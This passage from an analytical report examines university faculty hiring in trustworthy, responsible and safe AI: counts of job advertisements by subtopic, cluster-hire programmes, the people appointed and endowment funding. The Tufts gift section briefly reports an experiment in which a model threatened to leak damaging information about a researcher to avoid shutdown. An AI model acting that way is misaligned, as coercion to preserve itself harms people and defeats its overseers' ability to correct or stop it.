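| Stony Brook University | 2026 start | Assistant or associate professor | Computer science | Title | Trustworthy AI |
| Old Dominion University | 2026 start | Assistant or associate professor | Electrical and computer engineering | Title | AI, network and communications security |
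| UEA | 2026 | Associate professor | Computing sciences | Title | AI security, networks, infrastructure |
| University of York | 2026 | Lecturer | Computer science | Title | Safety analysis, AI |
| University of Bath | 2026 | Lecturer to reader | Computer science | Preferred | AI security, assurance, verification |
| University of Surrey | 2026 | Senior lecturer | Computer science | List | Trustworthy machine learning; AI for security |
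| UC Irvine | 2026 | Assistant professor | Electrical engineering and computer science | List | Interpretability, controllability, security, privacy, safety, evaluation |
| Binghamton University | 2026 | Associate or full professor | Computing | Title | Safe AI and society |
| Binghamton University | 2026 | Senior or equivalent | Computing | Title | Interpretability, alignment, safe scientific AI |
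| Binghamton University | 2026 | Senior or equivalent | Computing | Title | Secure AI and agentic systems |
| Binghamton University | 2026 | Senior or equivalent | Computing | Title | AI safety foundations |

The number of designations that appear in titles is high, 14 out of 24, probably because keyword searches find "Trustworthy AI" more easily in a title than in the middle of a long list like Wentworth's. There must be many more weak designations than the three in the table.

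The table excludes several advertisements that come close to qualifying. Kingston University's *Lecturer in Computer Science (AI)* (2026) includes "explainable and ethical AI" but none of the usual labels. The University of Georgia's *Hiring* is for an assistant professor in AI security, but the job began in August 2020. The university's undated page *Hiring Tenure-Track Assistant Professor Positions* still lists the department as "currently accepting" applications for a post in AI security, apparently the same one, so someone could easily count it in a later year by mistake.

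### Which subjects come up most often

An advertisement counts towards a subtopic if the department includes that subtopic in the research or expertise it wants, and one advertisement can count towards several. Labels such as "trustworthy AI" don't count by themselves. UT Austin's post and Binghamton's four senior posts are coded from their titles alone.

| Subtopic | Advertisements (of 24) | Universities (of 17) |
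| --- | --- | --- |
| Security and adversarial robustness | 12 | 9 |
| Explainability and interpretability | 7 | 6 |
| Fairness | 7 | 5 |
| Privacy | 3 | 3 |
| Formal verification | 3 | 3 |
| Safety assurance | 2 | 2 |
| Governance, including law and accountability | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation of AI models | 1 | 1 |

Six advertisements don't count towards any research topic because they give only a label or a general phrase such as "AI Safety Foundations". All the numbers are minimums, since some universities put more detail in a separate candidate brochure.

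Some terms could have been coded differently. Oklahoma's "robust" is not counted under security because it could just mean that a system copes with messy data. York's mention of explainability is not counted because it is only an example of a topic to keep up with. Irvine's "controllability" is the hardest to classify. It could mean keeping a powerful model under human direction, which is close to alignment, or getting an image generator to follow a prompt accurately. Counting it would raise the alignment total from one to two.

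Security's lead depends on which advertisements are counted. Four are in the sample because of AI security and don't use the words "safety", "trustworthy" or "responsible" for the AI research they describe: both of Bath's, the one from King's, and Binghamton's post in secure AI. Without them, security appears in eight of 20 advertisements, and explainability and fairness in seven each. At Arizona, Old Dominion and Surrey, the security work could also consist of using AI to defend ordinary networks. If these three aren't counted as AI security either, security drops to five, behind both explainability and fairness.

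Alignment ranks last or near last under every version of the rules, even though the searches looked specifically for permanent posts that mention it. Six advertisements mention explainability or interpretability without alignment, and none does the reverse. If departments were equally likely to mention either subject, a split this lopsided would happen about 3% of the time. Counting each university only once makes the split five to none, which would happen about 6% of the time. Both percentages are weak evidence because they assume a random sample, and this one is far from random. Still, only a very unusual bias would cause searches for alignment professorships to miss a large number of them.

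The subject tags in a 2025 set of computing listings on AcademicJobsOnline fit this result. Two positions were tagged "Trustworthy AI", one "Fairness in AI" and one "Cybersecurity". No position had a tag for safety or alignment.

### Could alignment researchers apply anyway?

A department may be happy to hire an alignment researcher even if its advertisement doesn't use the word "alignment." The word is fairly new in computer science and has several meanings, so a committee that wants many applicants might prefer a more familiar term.

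Roughly half of the 24 advertisements are broad enough to include alignment research. At Irvine, a study of whether language models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them could fit under interpretability, safety or evaluation. At Cork, the candidate would only have to persuade the committee that this work belongs in trustworthy AI, which shouldn't be difficult. Someone who studies alignment through mathematical theory would suit Glasgow, which is interested in "internal representations", the patterns inside a neural network that stand for things in its input. Binghamton's post in the foundations of AI safety could suit many alignment researchers.

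The other half of the advertisements ask for a second specialism that most alignment researchers lack, such as networking at East Anglia, safety analysis at York, and systems or programming languages at Boulder. An applicant to King's who works on attacks against language models might do well, but one who works on how to specify good goals probably would not.

Broad wording also gives more people a reason to apply. Stony Brook welcomes applicants from all areas of AI, so an alignment researcher would compete with people who work on speech recognition and everything else in the field, and the committee may have no member who can explain why the alignment researcher's work is good. Broad wording therefore weakens the inference that departments don't want alignment researchers, but it is poor evidence that they do. Binghamton's single mention of alignment is much clearer evidence than ten advertisements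 that merely leave room for it.

### Have the labels changed?

The table below gives each advertisement one of the four labels. The label is the first one used to describe AI itself in the title or, if the title uses none of them, in the text.

| When advertised | Trustworthy | Responsible | Safety | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 to 2024 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 to early 2026 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
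| Later in 2026 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The apparent shift from trustworthiness to safety and security is mostly due to Binghamton, which placed four of the five advertisements under "safety". The fifth is from York, whose group was using the word decades before chatbots became a concern. Without Binghamton, the last row has two posts in trustworthiness, one in safety and two in security, which is too few to show a trend. "Responsible" is rare as a main label throughout, although it appears in the text of some other advertisements.

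Successive advertisements from the same university are more informative because they at least compare like with like. Binghamton's labels changed almost every year:

- In 2023, Binghamton University (2023) wanted two senior people who apply AI and data science to "complex societal problems", such as those in healthcare.
- In October 2024, the label was "AI for Social Good", in Binghamton University's *Assistant Professor in Natural Language Processing or AI for Social Good* (2024).
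- In June 2025, it was trustworthy AI.
- For a September 2026 start, it was AI and Society, with safety as the first heading.
- In 2026, the school listed three senior openings with "safe" or "safety" in the title and one with "secure".

This change affects who is suited to apply. Someone who makes hospital schedules more efficient could have applied in 2023, but would have trouble presenting that work as research on the foundations of AI safety.

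The University of Bath's advertisements moved towards AI security. In early 2025 the University of Bath (2025) advertised up to seven posts in AI and machine learning. The general description named no safety subject, although it mentioned the university's doctoral training centre in accountable, responsible and transparent AI. By December, Bath listed AI security as a preferred area, and a later advertisement added assurance and verification. Bath may have widened the area because the earlier security search didn't find the right person, but the last two advertisements have different reference numbers and could be for different vacancies.

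The University of Georgia, by contrast, moved away from AI security. It ran a search in that field in 2020, but its *Assistant/Associate Professor Position in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) emphasised health-oriented, human-centred or gaming AI "and its ethical considerations". The 2020 search also shows that AI security was a subject for professorships before ChatGPT, so its appearance in recent titles is only partly new.

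### Why departments want these subjects

The simplest explanation is that departments hire in areas close to their existing research. York's safety post is in a safety assurance group. Glasgow attached its post to its Formal Analysis, Theory and Algorithms group and asked for proofs. Nottingham's hire would work with its Mixed Reality Lab and have access to robots, and the advertisement listed human-robot interaction as a suitable background. Binghamton's Institute for AI and Society already had strengths in misinformation and fake online behaviour, which explains why its advertisement puts bots under the safety heading.

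This would also explain the shortage of alignment posts. Most departments have a security group that can argue for another security professor, judge the applicants and share the teaching, but few have an alignment group to do the same. This explanation should be treated with some caution, because nearly every job advertisement praises the department's existing groups, and a reader could find a matching strength for almost any post. Binghamton's four senior openings fit the explanation less well, since at least one goes beyond the security and misinformation work the institute was known for.

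Grant funding has a similar effect. UEA justified its post by citing the priorities of UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, in smart infrastructure, trusted data and national resilience. That helps explain why a job in "trustworthy AI" involves so much computer networking. Binghamton required its full professor of trustworthy AI to have an "exceptional and sustained record" of winning federal research funding, and expected them to seek large grants from the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and others. A network security researcher could have spent 15 years building such a record. Alignment is a younger field and has relied heavily on philanthropists and companies for funding, so few senior alignment researchers could meet that requirement, however good their research.

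Money and existing strengths are hard to separate, since a department usually becomes strong in a subject by winning grants in it. Nottingham's post involves both, since the new professor spends the first three years on research within Responsible AI UK, a national programme, and would naturally work on what the programme covers. At Binghamton, money may be part of the reason for the change of label. In an article about its new AI centre, the university describes "research into safety, reliability, and transparency" as part of the centre's work and argues that AI won't last if people don't trust it. The article doesn't connect the centre to the four senior openings, so the link is only a guess.

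Teaching needs explain some of the choices of research area, especially security. Arizona needed people who could teach cyber science, and a specialist in AI-driven cybersecurity could start teaching it immediately. Glasgow expected its new lecturer to teach on an AI degree planned for September 2026. King's wanted someone who could teach core computer science modules, and even Nottingham, which did not insist on a computing doctorate, required the new hire to help teach the core curriculum. Cybersecurity is a standard degree subject with plenty of students, whereas alignment is at most an optional course in most places. But teaching needs explain little of the demand for explainability or fairness, which also rarely have their own degrees.

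Politics is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Arizona stated a preference for "bias and equity" in 2023, but by late 2025 it had changed this to "fairness" and listed cybersecurity ahead of it. Between those dates, the Trump administration began pressing universities to end diversity and equity programmes, which might well have made a public university careful with the word "equity". However, Arizona kept fairness as a subject, and other public universities did not seem to avoid the word "equity". Binghamton wrote that it valued candidates committed to "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and Irvine still required a statement on equity in September 2026.

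The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Bath and King's both advertised faculty positions in AI security that December. The universities may have followed the government's wording, but neither gave that as a reason, and York kept "AI Safety" in its job title the following summer.

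## What happens when a university hires a group for trustworthy or responsible AI?

A theme such as "responsible AI" can bring in people who do little research on AI safety. Ten people appear to have joined Maryland, Manchester and Utah through hiring programmes with such themes. Only three clearly work on a safety subtopic such as explainability or governance, and only one joined a computer science department. Most of the others study how people live with AI, or use AI to study something else, such as air pollution.

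### How a cluster hire works

In a cluster hire, the central administration usually offers money for several posts, and departments have to agree on a theme to get it. Old Dominion University ran this as a competition. Its provost, Brian Payne, wrote in a letter to colleagues that he invited department chairs to propose clusters based on the university's research strengths. He picked six in the first year, all related to AI.

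The University of Utah's *One-U RAI Cluster Hires Program* gives the clearest account of how a university hires such a group. Utah's Responsible AI Initiative belongs to the Scientific Computing and Imaging (SCI) Institute, which cannot appoint professors by itself, so it needs academic departments as partners. Each hiring theme must fit their plans as well as its own. The university names the likely home departments and the hiring committees by June so that the advertisements are ready by July.

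The new professor has a faculty appointment in a department and a research appointment at the institute. The initiative pays the salary and a third of the basic start-up package. The home department and the senior vice president for academic affairs each pay another third, so a $600,000 package would cost the department $200,000.

Professors hold tenure only in their home department, though the institute can comment when the department reviews their work. If an atmospheric scientist joins through the initiative and spends five years on the ethics of automated flood warnings, other atmospheric scientists will lead the tenure decision, and they may question why the professor has published so little about the atmosphere. Candidates have good reason to ask about this before accepting the job.

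Other universities match hires to departments differently. Manchester asked applicants which school and discipline would suit them, so a post wasn't assigned to a school until the university chose someone. In 2025, Daumé, the director of Maryland's AI institute, shared a notice telling applicants for assistant professorships to apply to ordinary departments and mention the institute in their cover letters. At Old Dominion, Daniel Takabi chairs the trustworthy AI cluster and answers questions about its posts in both cybersecurity and electrical engineering.

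Departments have a reason to interpret the theme loosely. A chair who needs a geographer but can get central university funding only for AI will look for a geographer who uses AI. This isn't dishonest, and the university may get an excellent geographer, but it means the theme is a poor guide to the research that follows.

The effects of cluster hiring are less clear. Payne writes that research has found higher productivity among professors in clusters and more collaboration among existing faculty. He also says cluster hiring could help universities keep up with new research that departments struggle to follow. But Payne was promoting his own programme, and the last benefit is only a potential one. The productivity finding also depends on whom the professors were compared with. If universities recruit people with strong records for clusters and give them extra money, those people will probably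 publish a lot anyway. A fair test would compare them with similar professors whom the same departments hired through ordinary searches. None of Payne's three points is about whether the new professors keep working on the cluster's theme.

### The five programmes

| University | Posts planned | Money | Departments | Theme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old Dominion | At least four in the cluster, within a goal of 25 AI hires | | Cybersecurity, computer science, electrical and computer engineering, sociology and criminal justice | Trustworthy AI |
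| Manchester | Six permanent academics, six postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students | £4.73 million over five years | Any of the four schools in the Faculty of Humanities | AI trust and security |
| Ohio State | 100 over five years | | Across the university | Foundational AI; applied AI; responsible AI and cybersecurity |
| Maryland | 40, including 30 tenured or tenure-track | More than $100 million over ten years, for a whole institute | Any college | Accessibility, learning, sustainability and social justice |
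| Utah | Three or four clusters | $100 million, for a whole initiative | An academic department together with the SCI Institute | Responsible AI in the environment, health and teaching |

The entries for Old Dominion and Ohio State are blank because their announcements gave no budget. The other amounts are hard to compare because Maryland's and Utah's pay for much more than professors.

Kendall announced on Old Dominion's website that the 25 hires would be tenured or on the tenure track and could work in any department. Trustworthy AI was one of six themes, which also included particle accelerators, special education and shipbuilding, so most of the 25 were not meant to work on it.

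Old Dominion University's trustworthy AI cluster is mainly a security cluster, with one post for a social scientist. The university wanted the cluster's leader to work on the security, safety and privacy of AI systems. The advertisement for the *Assistant Professor of Trustworthy AI in Computer Science* describes the area as "Cybersecurity & AI", and the later post in electrical and computer engineering is mostly about networks. The remaining post was for a criminologist or sociologist who would teach existing courses.

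According to the University of Manchester's *£4.7 million investment in AI and trust capability to enhance research* (2024), £2.73 million came from a central reserve fund and £2 million from the Faculty of Humanities. At about £57,000 each, the middle of the advertised salary range, six academics would cost £1.7 million over five years, before pensions and other employment costs. The investment ends after those five years but the academic posts are permanent, so the faculty will presumably have to find the money for their salaries afterwards.

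When the University of Manchester advertised for a *Lecturer or Senior Lecturer in AI Trust and Security* (2025), it invited applicants from any discipline and suggested a range of topics, including the reliability of AI, its regulation and its use in organised fraud. In a notice to computational linguists, the university also listed the analysis of large language models as one of the areas it wanted.

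**Ohio State.** Ohio State University's *Ohio State to hire 100 new faculty with AI expertise* (2025) describes the purpose of the responsible AI and cybersecurity cohort as ethical innovation and digital security. It doesn't specify how many of the 100 posts each cohort will get. An equal split would put about 33 people in this one, or six or seven a year. A large share could specialize in protecting ordinary computer networks.

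Teaching is a major reason for the plan. Ohio State University describes the new professors as a way to sustain its AI Fluency initiative, which is meant to teach every undergraduate to use AI in their own subject. That requires people in many departments who can teach with AI. A historian could do this well without ever studying whether AI is safe.

The University of Maryland (2024) described its AI institute as focused on responsible and ethical AI for the public good. But the university's *UMD Hiring 40 Faculty Members for AI Institute* required a strong research interest in accessibility, sustainability, social justice or learning. Someone who studies whether language models deceive their users would have had no obvious area to apply under. They could have presented this as social justice work, perhaps by studying which users a model misleads most, but that would have changed the research.

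**Utah.** The university launched its $100 million initiative in October 2023 (Deseret News, 2025). According to NJEdge's *Guiding Responsible AI Innovation at the Nexus of Research and Real-World Impact* (2025), an article from a New Jersey education network, Utah uses "responsible" to mean AI that benefits society while protecting privacy and civil rights and promoting fairness, accountability and transparency. Three of these aims are close to subtopics in the advertisements: privacy, fairness and governance. However, the posts are in fields that apply AI, such as environmental forecasting and workforce training.

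### Who got the jobs

The University of Maryland (2026) named its first five appointees in February 2026. For Utah, the SCI Institute's *SCI Welcomes Four New Faculty Members* identifies three people as cluster hires. The fourth, a computer scientist who works on data visualisation, doesn't have that label and is not in the table.

Manchester's appointees are harder to identify. The University of Manchester staff profile *João C. Magalhães* gives his title as Senior Lecturer in AI Trust and Security, which matches the advertised posts. The university's page *Jennifer Cearns* describes her as a core member of the new cluster, and Manchester Lit & Phil's talk page, *Truth in the Age of Algorithms*, gives her title as Lecturer in AI, so she very probably holds one of the six posts.

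The last column uses the same nine subtopics as the count of advertisements.

| Appointee | University and department | Rank | Research | Subtopic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilaria Canavotto | Maryland, philosophy | Assistant professor | Logic, AI and law | Unclear |
| Yu Gan | Maryland, bioengineering | Associate professor | Medical images, including explainable machine learning | Explainability |
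| Ritwik Gupta | Maryland, computer science | Assistant professor | Computer vision for climate science, disaster response and national security | None |
| Yulin Hswen | Maryland, epidemiology and biostatistics | Associate professor | Public health, studied through social media and search data | None |
| Swati Srivastava | Maryland, government and politics | Associate professor | Corporate power and the politics of AI | Governance |
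| João C. Magalhães | Manchester, humanities faculty | Senior lecturer | Governance of online platforms and AI | Governance |
| Jennifer Cearns | Manchester, social anthropology | Lecturer | Trust and intimacy between people and AI | None |
| Jihyun Rho | Utah, educational psychology | Assistant professor | Learning from visual information, and how AI changes it | None |
| He Yin | Utah, environment, society and sustainability | Associate professor | Satellite monitoring of land, conflict and disasters | None |
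| Jingqiu Mao | Utah, atmospheric sciences | Professor, from May 2027 | Air quality and atmospheric chemistry | None |

Two people work on governance and one on explainability. Nobody clearly works on alignment, evaluation or AI security. Gupta's biography mentions national security, but as an application of computer vision, not as work on protecting AI systems from attack.

Canavotto is the hardest to classify. She studies how formal models can improve our understanding of decisions in AI systems and in law. Her work could help someone write rules for an AI system to follow, which is close to alignment, or help a court assess an automated decision, which is governance. Her biography isn't detailed enough to tell which.

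Three is a minimum because short biographies leave out a lot. If any research on the ethical or social side of AI counts as responsible AI, Canavotto, Hswen, Cearns and Rho also qualify, which makes seven out of ten. The universities could fairly cite that number, but three is the better measure of whether these programmes employ people to make AI systems safer.

Half of the 24 advertisements mention security, but nobody in the table works on it. This is partly because of who is missing from the table. Old Dominion has the cluster most focused on security, and it isn't clear whom it hired. The university's staff list for August 2025 includes a new assistant professor of computer science, but it gives only names and titles, so it doesn't show whether that person filled the cluster's post. It is also unclear who joined Ohio State's first group, which was due in autumn 2026.

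The departments where people are hired matter as much as their research topics. Of the ten, only Gupta has a post that would fit Wills's rules for computer science positions, so a survey of computer science alone would miss nearly everything these programmes have done.

### Did the theme shape the choice?

One way to judge is to ask whether the same person would have been as natural a choice for a position advertised simply as AI.

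The University of Manchester probably would not have hired the same people through a general search for AI researchers. Magalhães studies how AI and social media change politics, and Cearns studies how people come to trust AI. Both fit the cluster's title much better than they would fit a general search. The rest of the group is similar. The university's *AI Trust and Security* lists projects on AI in fraud, on compliance in banks and on romantic relationships with chatbots. Some of the people running these projects may also hold posts funded by the investment, but the page doesn't give their ranks.

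"Security" at Manchester has become mostly a subject for criminologists. The advertisements included the question of how to make AI robust against exploitation, which also concerns engineers, but none of the listed projects is about defending a model from attack or examines how a language model works inside. This work is useful and is what one would expect from a humanities faculty, but an engineer who joined because of the word "security" might find few colleagues working on similar problems.

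The theme seems to have influenced some of Maryland's five hires. Srivastava's research on the power of technology companies and Canavotto's on AI and law both suit an institute for ethical AI. Gupta and Gan would be strong candidates in almost any AI search. The institute's four areas may have influenced the choice more than the idea of responsibility did, since Gupta's work on climate science fits one area, sustainability, and Hswen's on how living conditions affect health is close to another, social justice. For teaching posts, the University of Maryland considers "all areas of AI", according to its *Lecturer/Senior Lecturer* advertisement.

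At Utah, the three areas of application clearly shaped the choice, while "responsible" seems to have made little difference. Yin and Mao would both suit a programme called "AI for the environment". A reasonable defence of Utah is that a person can practise responsible AI without making it their subject. Yin aims for sustainable and just environmental management, and careful use of satellite data may do more good than another paper on principles. Utah says it especially wants people who combine social and technical expertise. But by that standard nearly any conscientious scientist who uses AI could qualify, so we learn very little from the label about what they study.

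General AI programmes can use much the same language. The *AI Faculty Cluster Hire* at the University at Albany, in New York State, has no word like "safety" or "trustworthy" in its title, but its description mentions ethical considerations and reads much like Maryland's. The programme had hired 18 faculty members and an interim director when that page was written.

Universities have also been using the label "AI" more broadly. Maryland counted "100-plus" faculty members in AI in November 2024 and more than 200 in February 2026, after its institute had announced only five. Perhaps many existing professors took up AI in those 15 months, or the university began to count more loosely. Ohio State counts about 300 people. The university describes them as innovating with AI in their fields, while Siddiqi, reporting for an Ohio business newspaper, describes them as working with AI tools, which must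 be true of most professors by now.

Ohio State University has recently advertised for a computer scientist who works on AI for healthcare (*Tenure-Track Faculty Position, Open Rank*) and for an artist (*Assistant Professor of AI in the Visual Arts*). The artist's post is shared equally between the art department and an arts computing centre, with tenure in art. Neither post is advertised as one of the 100. The university's *College of Arts and Sciences launches Arts and Humanities AI Institute* (2026) reports several more tenure-track searches in the arts and humanities. If these posts belong to the plan, the responsible AI cohort may be a small part of it.

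### Slow searches and empty posts

None of the five universities appears to have cancelled its programme, but most have taken longer than they planned.

Old Dominion University has had trouble finding a leader for its trustworthy AI cluster. It first advertised the post, for an associate or full professor of cybersecurity, with a start in autumn 2025. It advertised again in September 2025, in *Associate or Full Professor of Trustworthy AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), with a start in July 2026. In December it posted the job a third time, in *Associate/Full Professor of Trustworthy AI in Cybersecurity* (2025), with a deadline in January. The first search probably failed, although someone could have accepted the job and then withdrawn.

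Another copy of the posting, Old Dominion University's *Associate or Full Professor of Trustworthy AI in Cybersecurity*, has a different position number from the September version. The two probably advertise one vacancy rather than two, since both are for the leader of the same cluster, which presumably needs only one.

The position's rank may explain this better than its subject. In CRA's survey, departments had more trouble filling associate professorships than assistant professorships. Established professors have laboratories, students and often tenure where they are. Old Dominion also planned for the junior members to start at the same time as the leader, so some of them may have spent their first year in a cluster without a leader.

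Payne reports 22 hires across the whole AI programme against the goal of 25, and says that searches for the unfilled posts continued. That is 88% of the goal, but the total also covers searches outside the clusters, so the clusters themselves filled fewer than 22 posts unless those other searches hired nobody.

Manchester moved quickly at first. The University of Manchester's *Lecturer/Senior Lecturer in AI Trust and Security* advertised all six permanent posts on 30 May 2024 and closed 18 days later. In April 2025 the university advertised three posts. If these were left over from the first round, that round had filled only three of the six. The University of Manchester's *Lecturer / Senior Lecturer in AI Trust and Security (Criminology)* (2026) opened a third search in January 2026, 20 months after the university announced the funding. ISPR's *Jobs*, a notice on a research society's website,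 shows that the cluster was also recruiting three postdoctoral researchers that month.

After two broad searches, the third was for a criminologist with expertise in AI and machine learning. Few people have both backgrounds, and a narrower advertisement usually attracts fewer applicants. But criminologists can see from it that the job is for them, which may have made it seem worth trying.

Utah's first cluster hires arrived almost three years after the initiative began. In its *One-U Responsible Artificial Intelligence Annual Report 2023–2024*, the University of Utah planned to "launch our initial cluster hires early next year". By February 2025, it expected hiring to pick up later that year. Rho and Yin started in autumn 2026. If "launch" meant starting the searches, the delay was only months, because an ordinary search takes most of a year.

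Utah has not yet begun to hire for health, one of its three areas. Researchers have trouble getting access to the university's patient records, and Utah wants to fix this first. That seems wise, because a specialist in medical AI who could not get the data would lose much of the time before the tenure decision and might well leave.

The University of Maryland has filled five of its 30 tenured and tenure-track posts. At five a year, filling the other 25 would take until about 2031. The university's job posting, *Senior Tenure Track Faculty (Open Rank, Joint Appointment)*, limits the second round to associate and full professors, the ranks that Old Dominion has found hard to recruit. So a new PhD or postdoctoral researcher in AI ethics can join the institute only through a department that happens to be hiring.

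These delays weaken the argument that clusters help universities keep up with new research. Utah chose its three areas in 2023, and its next professor will arrive in 2027. Old Dominion has already added secure AI for healthcare to its trustworthy AI cluster, and its three new clusters for 2025–26 are all about resilience, including one on coastal infrastructure.

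## Who pays for these positions?

Universities seem to pay for most of these positions out of their ordinary budgets. Since 2018, donors have given more than $100 million for AI professorships and related research, but rarely mention safety. Foundations that worry about AI risk pay for safety research at universities, mostly through grants to professors who already have jobs.

### What an endowment pays for

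The university invests the gift behind an endowed chair and spends a small percentage of the fund each year. At 4%, a $20 million fund pays $800,000 a year and a $1 million fund pays $40,000. The payments are supposed to continue forever and keep up with inflation, so the university can't spend everything the investments earn.

American universities spend a little more than 4% of their endowments each year. NACUBO, an association of college finance officers, and the investment firm Commonfund surveyed 657 colleges, universities and related foundations. These institutions spent an average of 4.9% of their endowments in the year to June 2025, and their normal spending policies called for 4.7%. Figures from NACUBO (2025) for the previous ten years range from 4.0% to 5.6% for endowments between $51 million and $500 million, so 4% is a cautious assumption. Endowed faculty positions get 11% of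 what universities spend under their normal policies, while student financial aid gets 47%.

A fall in the stock market reduces the payout gradually. Cambridge Associates' *College and University Investment Pool Returns* reports that 70% of the institutions it studied spend a percentage of the fund's average value over a period, usually several years. If a $20 million fund holds steady for two years and then drops to $14 million, the chair's budget falls to $720,000 at 4% of the three-year average. Without the averaging, it would fall to $560,000, and the professor might have to let students go halfway through their doctorates.

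Four gifts show how much the size matters:

- Michigan State University's *Broad College gifted $1M for endowed professorship in responsible artificial intelligence* announced a chair in the business school in 2018.
- UC Irvine (2025) established a chair in AI with $2 million from the software company SAP.
- Barone (2025), in *$13.7M gift establishes endowed Computer Science chair focused on artificial intelligence*, describes a gift to Georgetown University from Robert and Allison Bertrand.
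- Google gave $10 million for the Hinton Chair in AI and the university matched it, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

For comparison, *Segal Endowed Professorship in AI* (2026), an advertisement from Harvey Mudd College, a small college in California, offers an assistant professor $115,000 to $135,000 for nine months' work. The last column of the table uses the midpoint, $125,000.

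| Endowment | Yearly payout at 4% | Yearly payout at 4.9% | Salaries covered at 4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million (Michigan State) | $40,000 | $49,000 | 0.3 |
| $2 million (Irvine) | $80,000 | $98,000 | 0.6 |
| $13.7 million (Georgetown) | $548,000 | $671,000 | 4.4 |
| $20 million (Toronto) | $800,000 | $980,000 | 6.4 |

The Toronto row is an upper limit, because part of the $20 million is for research costs and may not be in the endowment.

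An endowment that pays out 4% a year would need about $3.1 million to fund one $125,000 salary forever, before pensions and health insurance. Universities seem to charge donors close to that for a professorship. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reports that a $75 million matching challenge created 30 endowed professorships. That is $2.5 million each, or more if the $75 million leaves out some of the donors' own contributions.

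A $1 million gift therefore can't create a professorship without help from the university. It can top up the salary of someone who already works there, or pay for a student. The Hinton Chair could support a professor and a research group.

Even a large gift doesn't always add a professor. The University of Washington's *$10 million gift from Charles and Lisa Simonyi establishes AI@UW* (2025) names Noah Smith as the first holder of a new endowed chair in AI, but Smith already held a chair there named after Amazon. The University of Oxford's *Oxford establishes Ashall Professorship in Artificial Intelligence following Ashall donation* announced that the new chair had gone to Michael Wooldridge, who was already a computer scientist at Oxford. If an endowment takes over an existing salary, the department may be able to hire someone else with the money it saves. But the donor's terms don't apply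 to that second person, who could work on a subject unrelated to AI safety, such as databases.

Some donors give money for the university to spend directly. Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, committed $30 million to a new centre, according to Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The university can spend all of it on the centre's leaders, faculty researchers and research. That would be $3 million a year over ten years, whereas an endowment of the same size would pay $1.2 million a year at 4%. But the money runs out, and tenured professors usually stay much longer than ten years.

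### What the donors asked for

Ten gifts illustrate what donors want from an AI professorship or institute. Only the gifts to Michigan State and Binghamton are clearly for one of the subjects that qualify a position as designated.

Michigan State's chair covers responsible AI as a business subject. The donor, technology executive Manoj Saxena, wanted to train future business leaders in the ethical choices that AI involves. The chair might suit a researcher who studies whether companies use AI fairly in hiring, but probably not one who studies whether a model would deceive its developers.

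Harvey Mudd will take a scholar of AI from any discipline, but applicants have to explain in their cover letters how they would bring the ethical, societal or human side of AI into their work and teaching. The committee can reject people over their answers, so this requirement can affect hiring in a way that a sentence about ethics in a press release doesn't. A specialist in speech recognition with thoughtful views on privacy could still do well.

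Of the general AI gifts, the one to Tufts comes closest to the concerns of alignment researchers. Tufts University's *A gift to the Tufts Institute for Artificial Intelligence funds university-wide discovery* describes an experiment in which a model threatened to release damaging information about a researcher to avoid being shut down. The article presents this as the kind of problem Tufts researchers want to prevent, for example by adding provable checks to AI systems. The donors, an anonymous couple, want to attract people committed to "intelligent and responsible computing". However, the goal is to hire five professors across four schools, including the schools of nutrition and international affairs, so most of the five may work on other topics.

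Robert Bertrand donated the money for Georgetown's chair, which is for research and teaching related to AI. Almost any distinguished AI researcher could meet the hopes that he and the university have expressed for it. Bertrand talks mainly about preparing graduates for AI in business, the military, health care and government. The university's interim president hopes the chair will inform AI's "ethical evolution", and the head of computer science wants someone who connects AI research with people's lives.

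The largest of the ten gifts, $50 million from Rika and Joe Mansueto, is for people who use AI. The University of Chicago's *$50 million gift to advance UChicago research and support faculty in AI* describes a plan to raise nearly $200 million for 20 scholars in fields from the arts to medicine. That is almost $10 million per scholar, about four times what the earlier challenge raised per professorship, though the new plan also pays for other research and teaching. The University of Chicago Magazine's *University news highlights* dates the announcement to April 2026, so most of the money had probably not been raised by the end of the year.

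| University | Gift | Subject | Whom it pays for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan State | $1 million | Responsible AI in business | Unclear |
| Oxford | Amount not given; matched by the university | Foundations of AI | Existing professor |
| UC Irvine | $2 million | AI | Unclear |
| Georgetown | $13.7 million | AI research and teaching | New professor |
| Washington | $10 million | AI and emerging technologies | Existing professor, and a wider initiative |
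| Toronto | $10 million; matched by the university | AI | New professor |
| Chicago | $50 million | Use of AI and computing in any field | 20 scholars, some perhaps already there |
| Tufts | Amount not given | AI, with an interest in responsible computing | Institute costs and, with other gifts, five professors |
| Harvey Mudd | Amount not given | AI and its effects on people | New professor |
| Binghamton | $30 million | Responsible AI, including safety and alignment | Leaders, researchers and research costs |

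Binghamton is the most likely case of a donor paying for safety positions. The centre's four research areas are safety and security, transparency and interpretability, repeatable science, and "values alignment", which includes building fail-safes against harmful behaviour. These closely match the university's four senior openings in 2026, one of which, in "AI Interpretability, Alignment, and Safe Scientific AI", covers three of the four areas. Since Secunda's gift can pay for faculty researchers, it probably pays for at least some of these posts, though Binghamton hasn't said so. The professors the university already cites as examples mostly do other work, such as detecting AI-generated content, studying online abuse and building robots for visually impaired people.

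### The Hinton Chair, and chairs in AI safety

Toronto's announcement of the chair named after Geoffrey Hinton describes a position for fundamental, curiosity-driven research that will also lead to new AI applications and start-ups. It does not mention safety, although Hinton has campaigned on the dangers of AI since leaving Google in 2023.

The announcement's closest reference to safety is the phrase "responsible research", in a quotation from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The gift agreement may be more detailed, but if safety had been a condition, both Toronto and Google would have had good reason to mention it. The professor who gets the chair can still work on safety.

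Six weeks later, the University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* (2026) announced a separate gift of US$700,000 from the foundation Good Ventures for Hinton's safety work. The gift supports his public advocacy and does not create a faculty post. The chair has at least 20 times as much money, even if the university stated the chair's funding in Canadian dollars.

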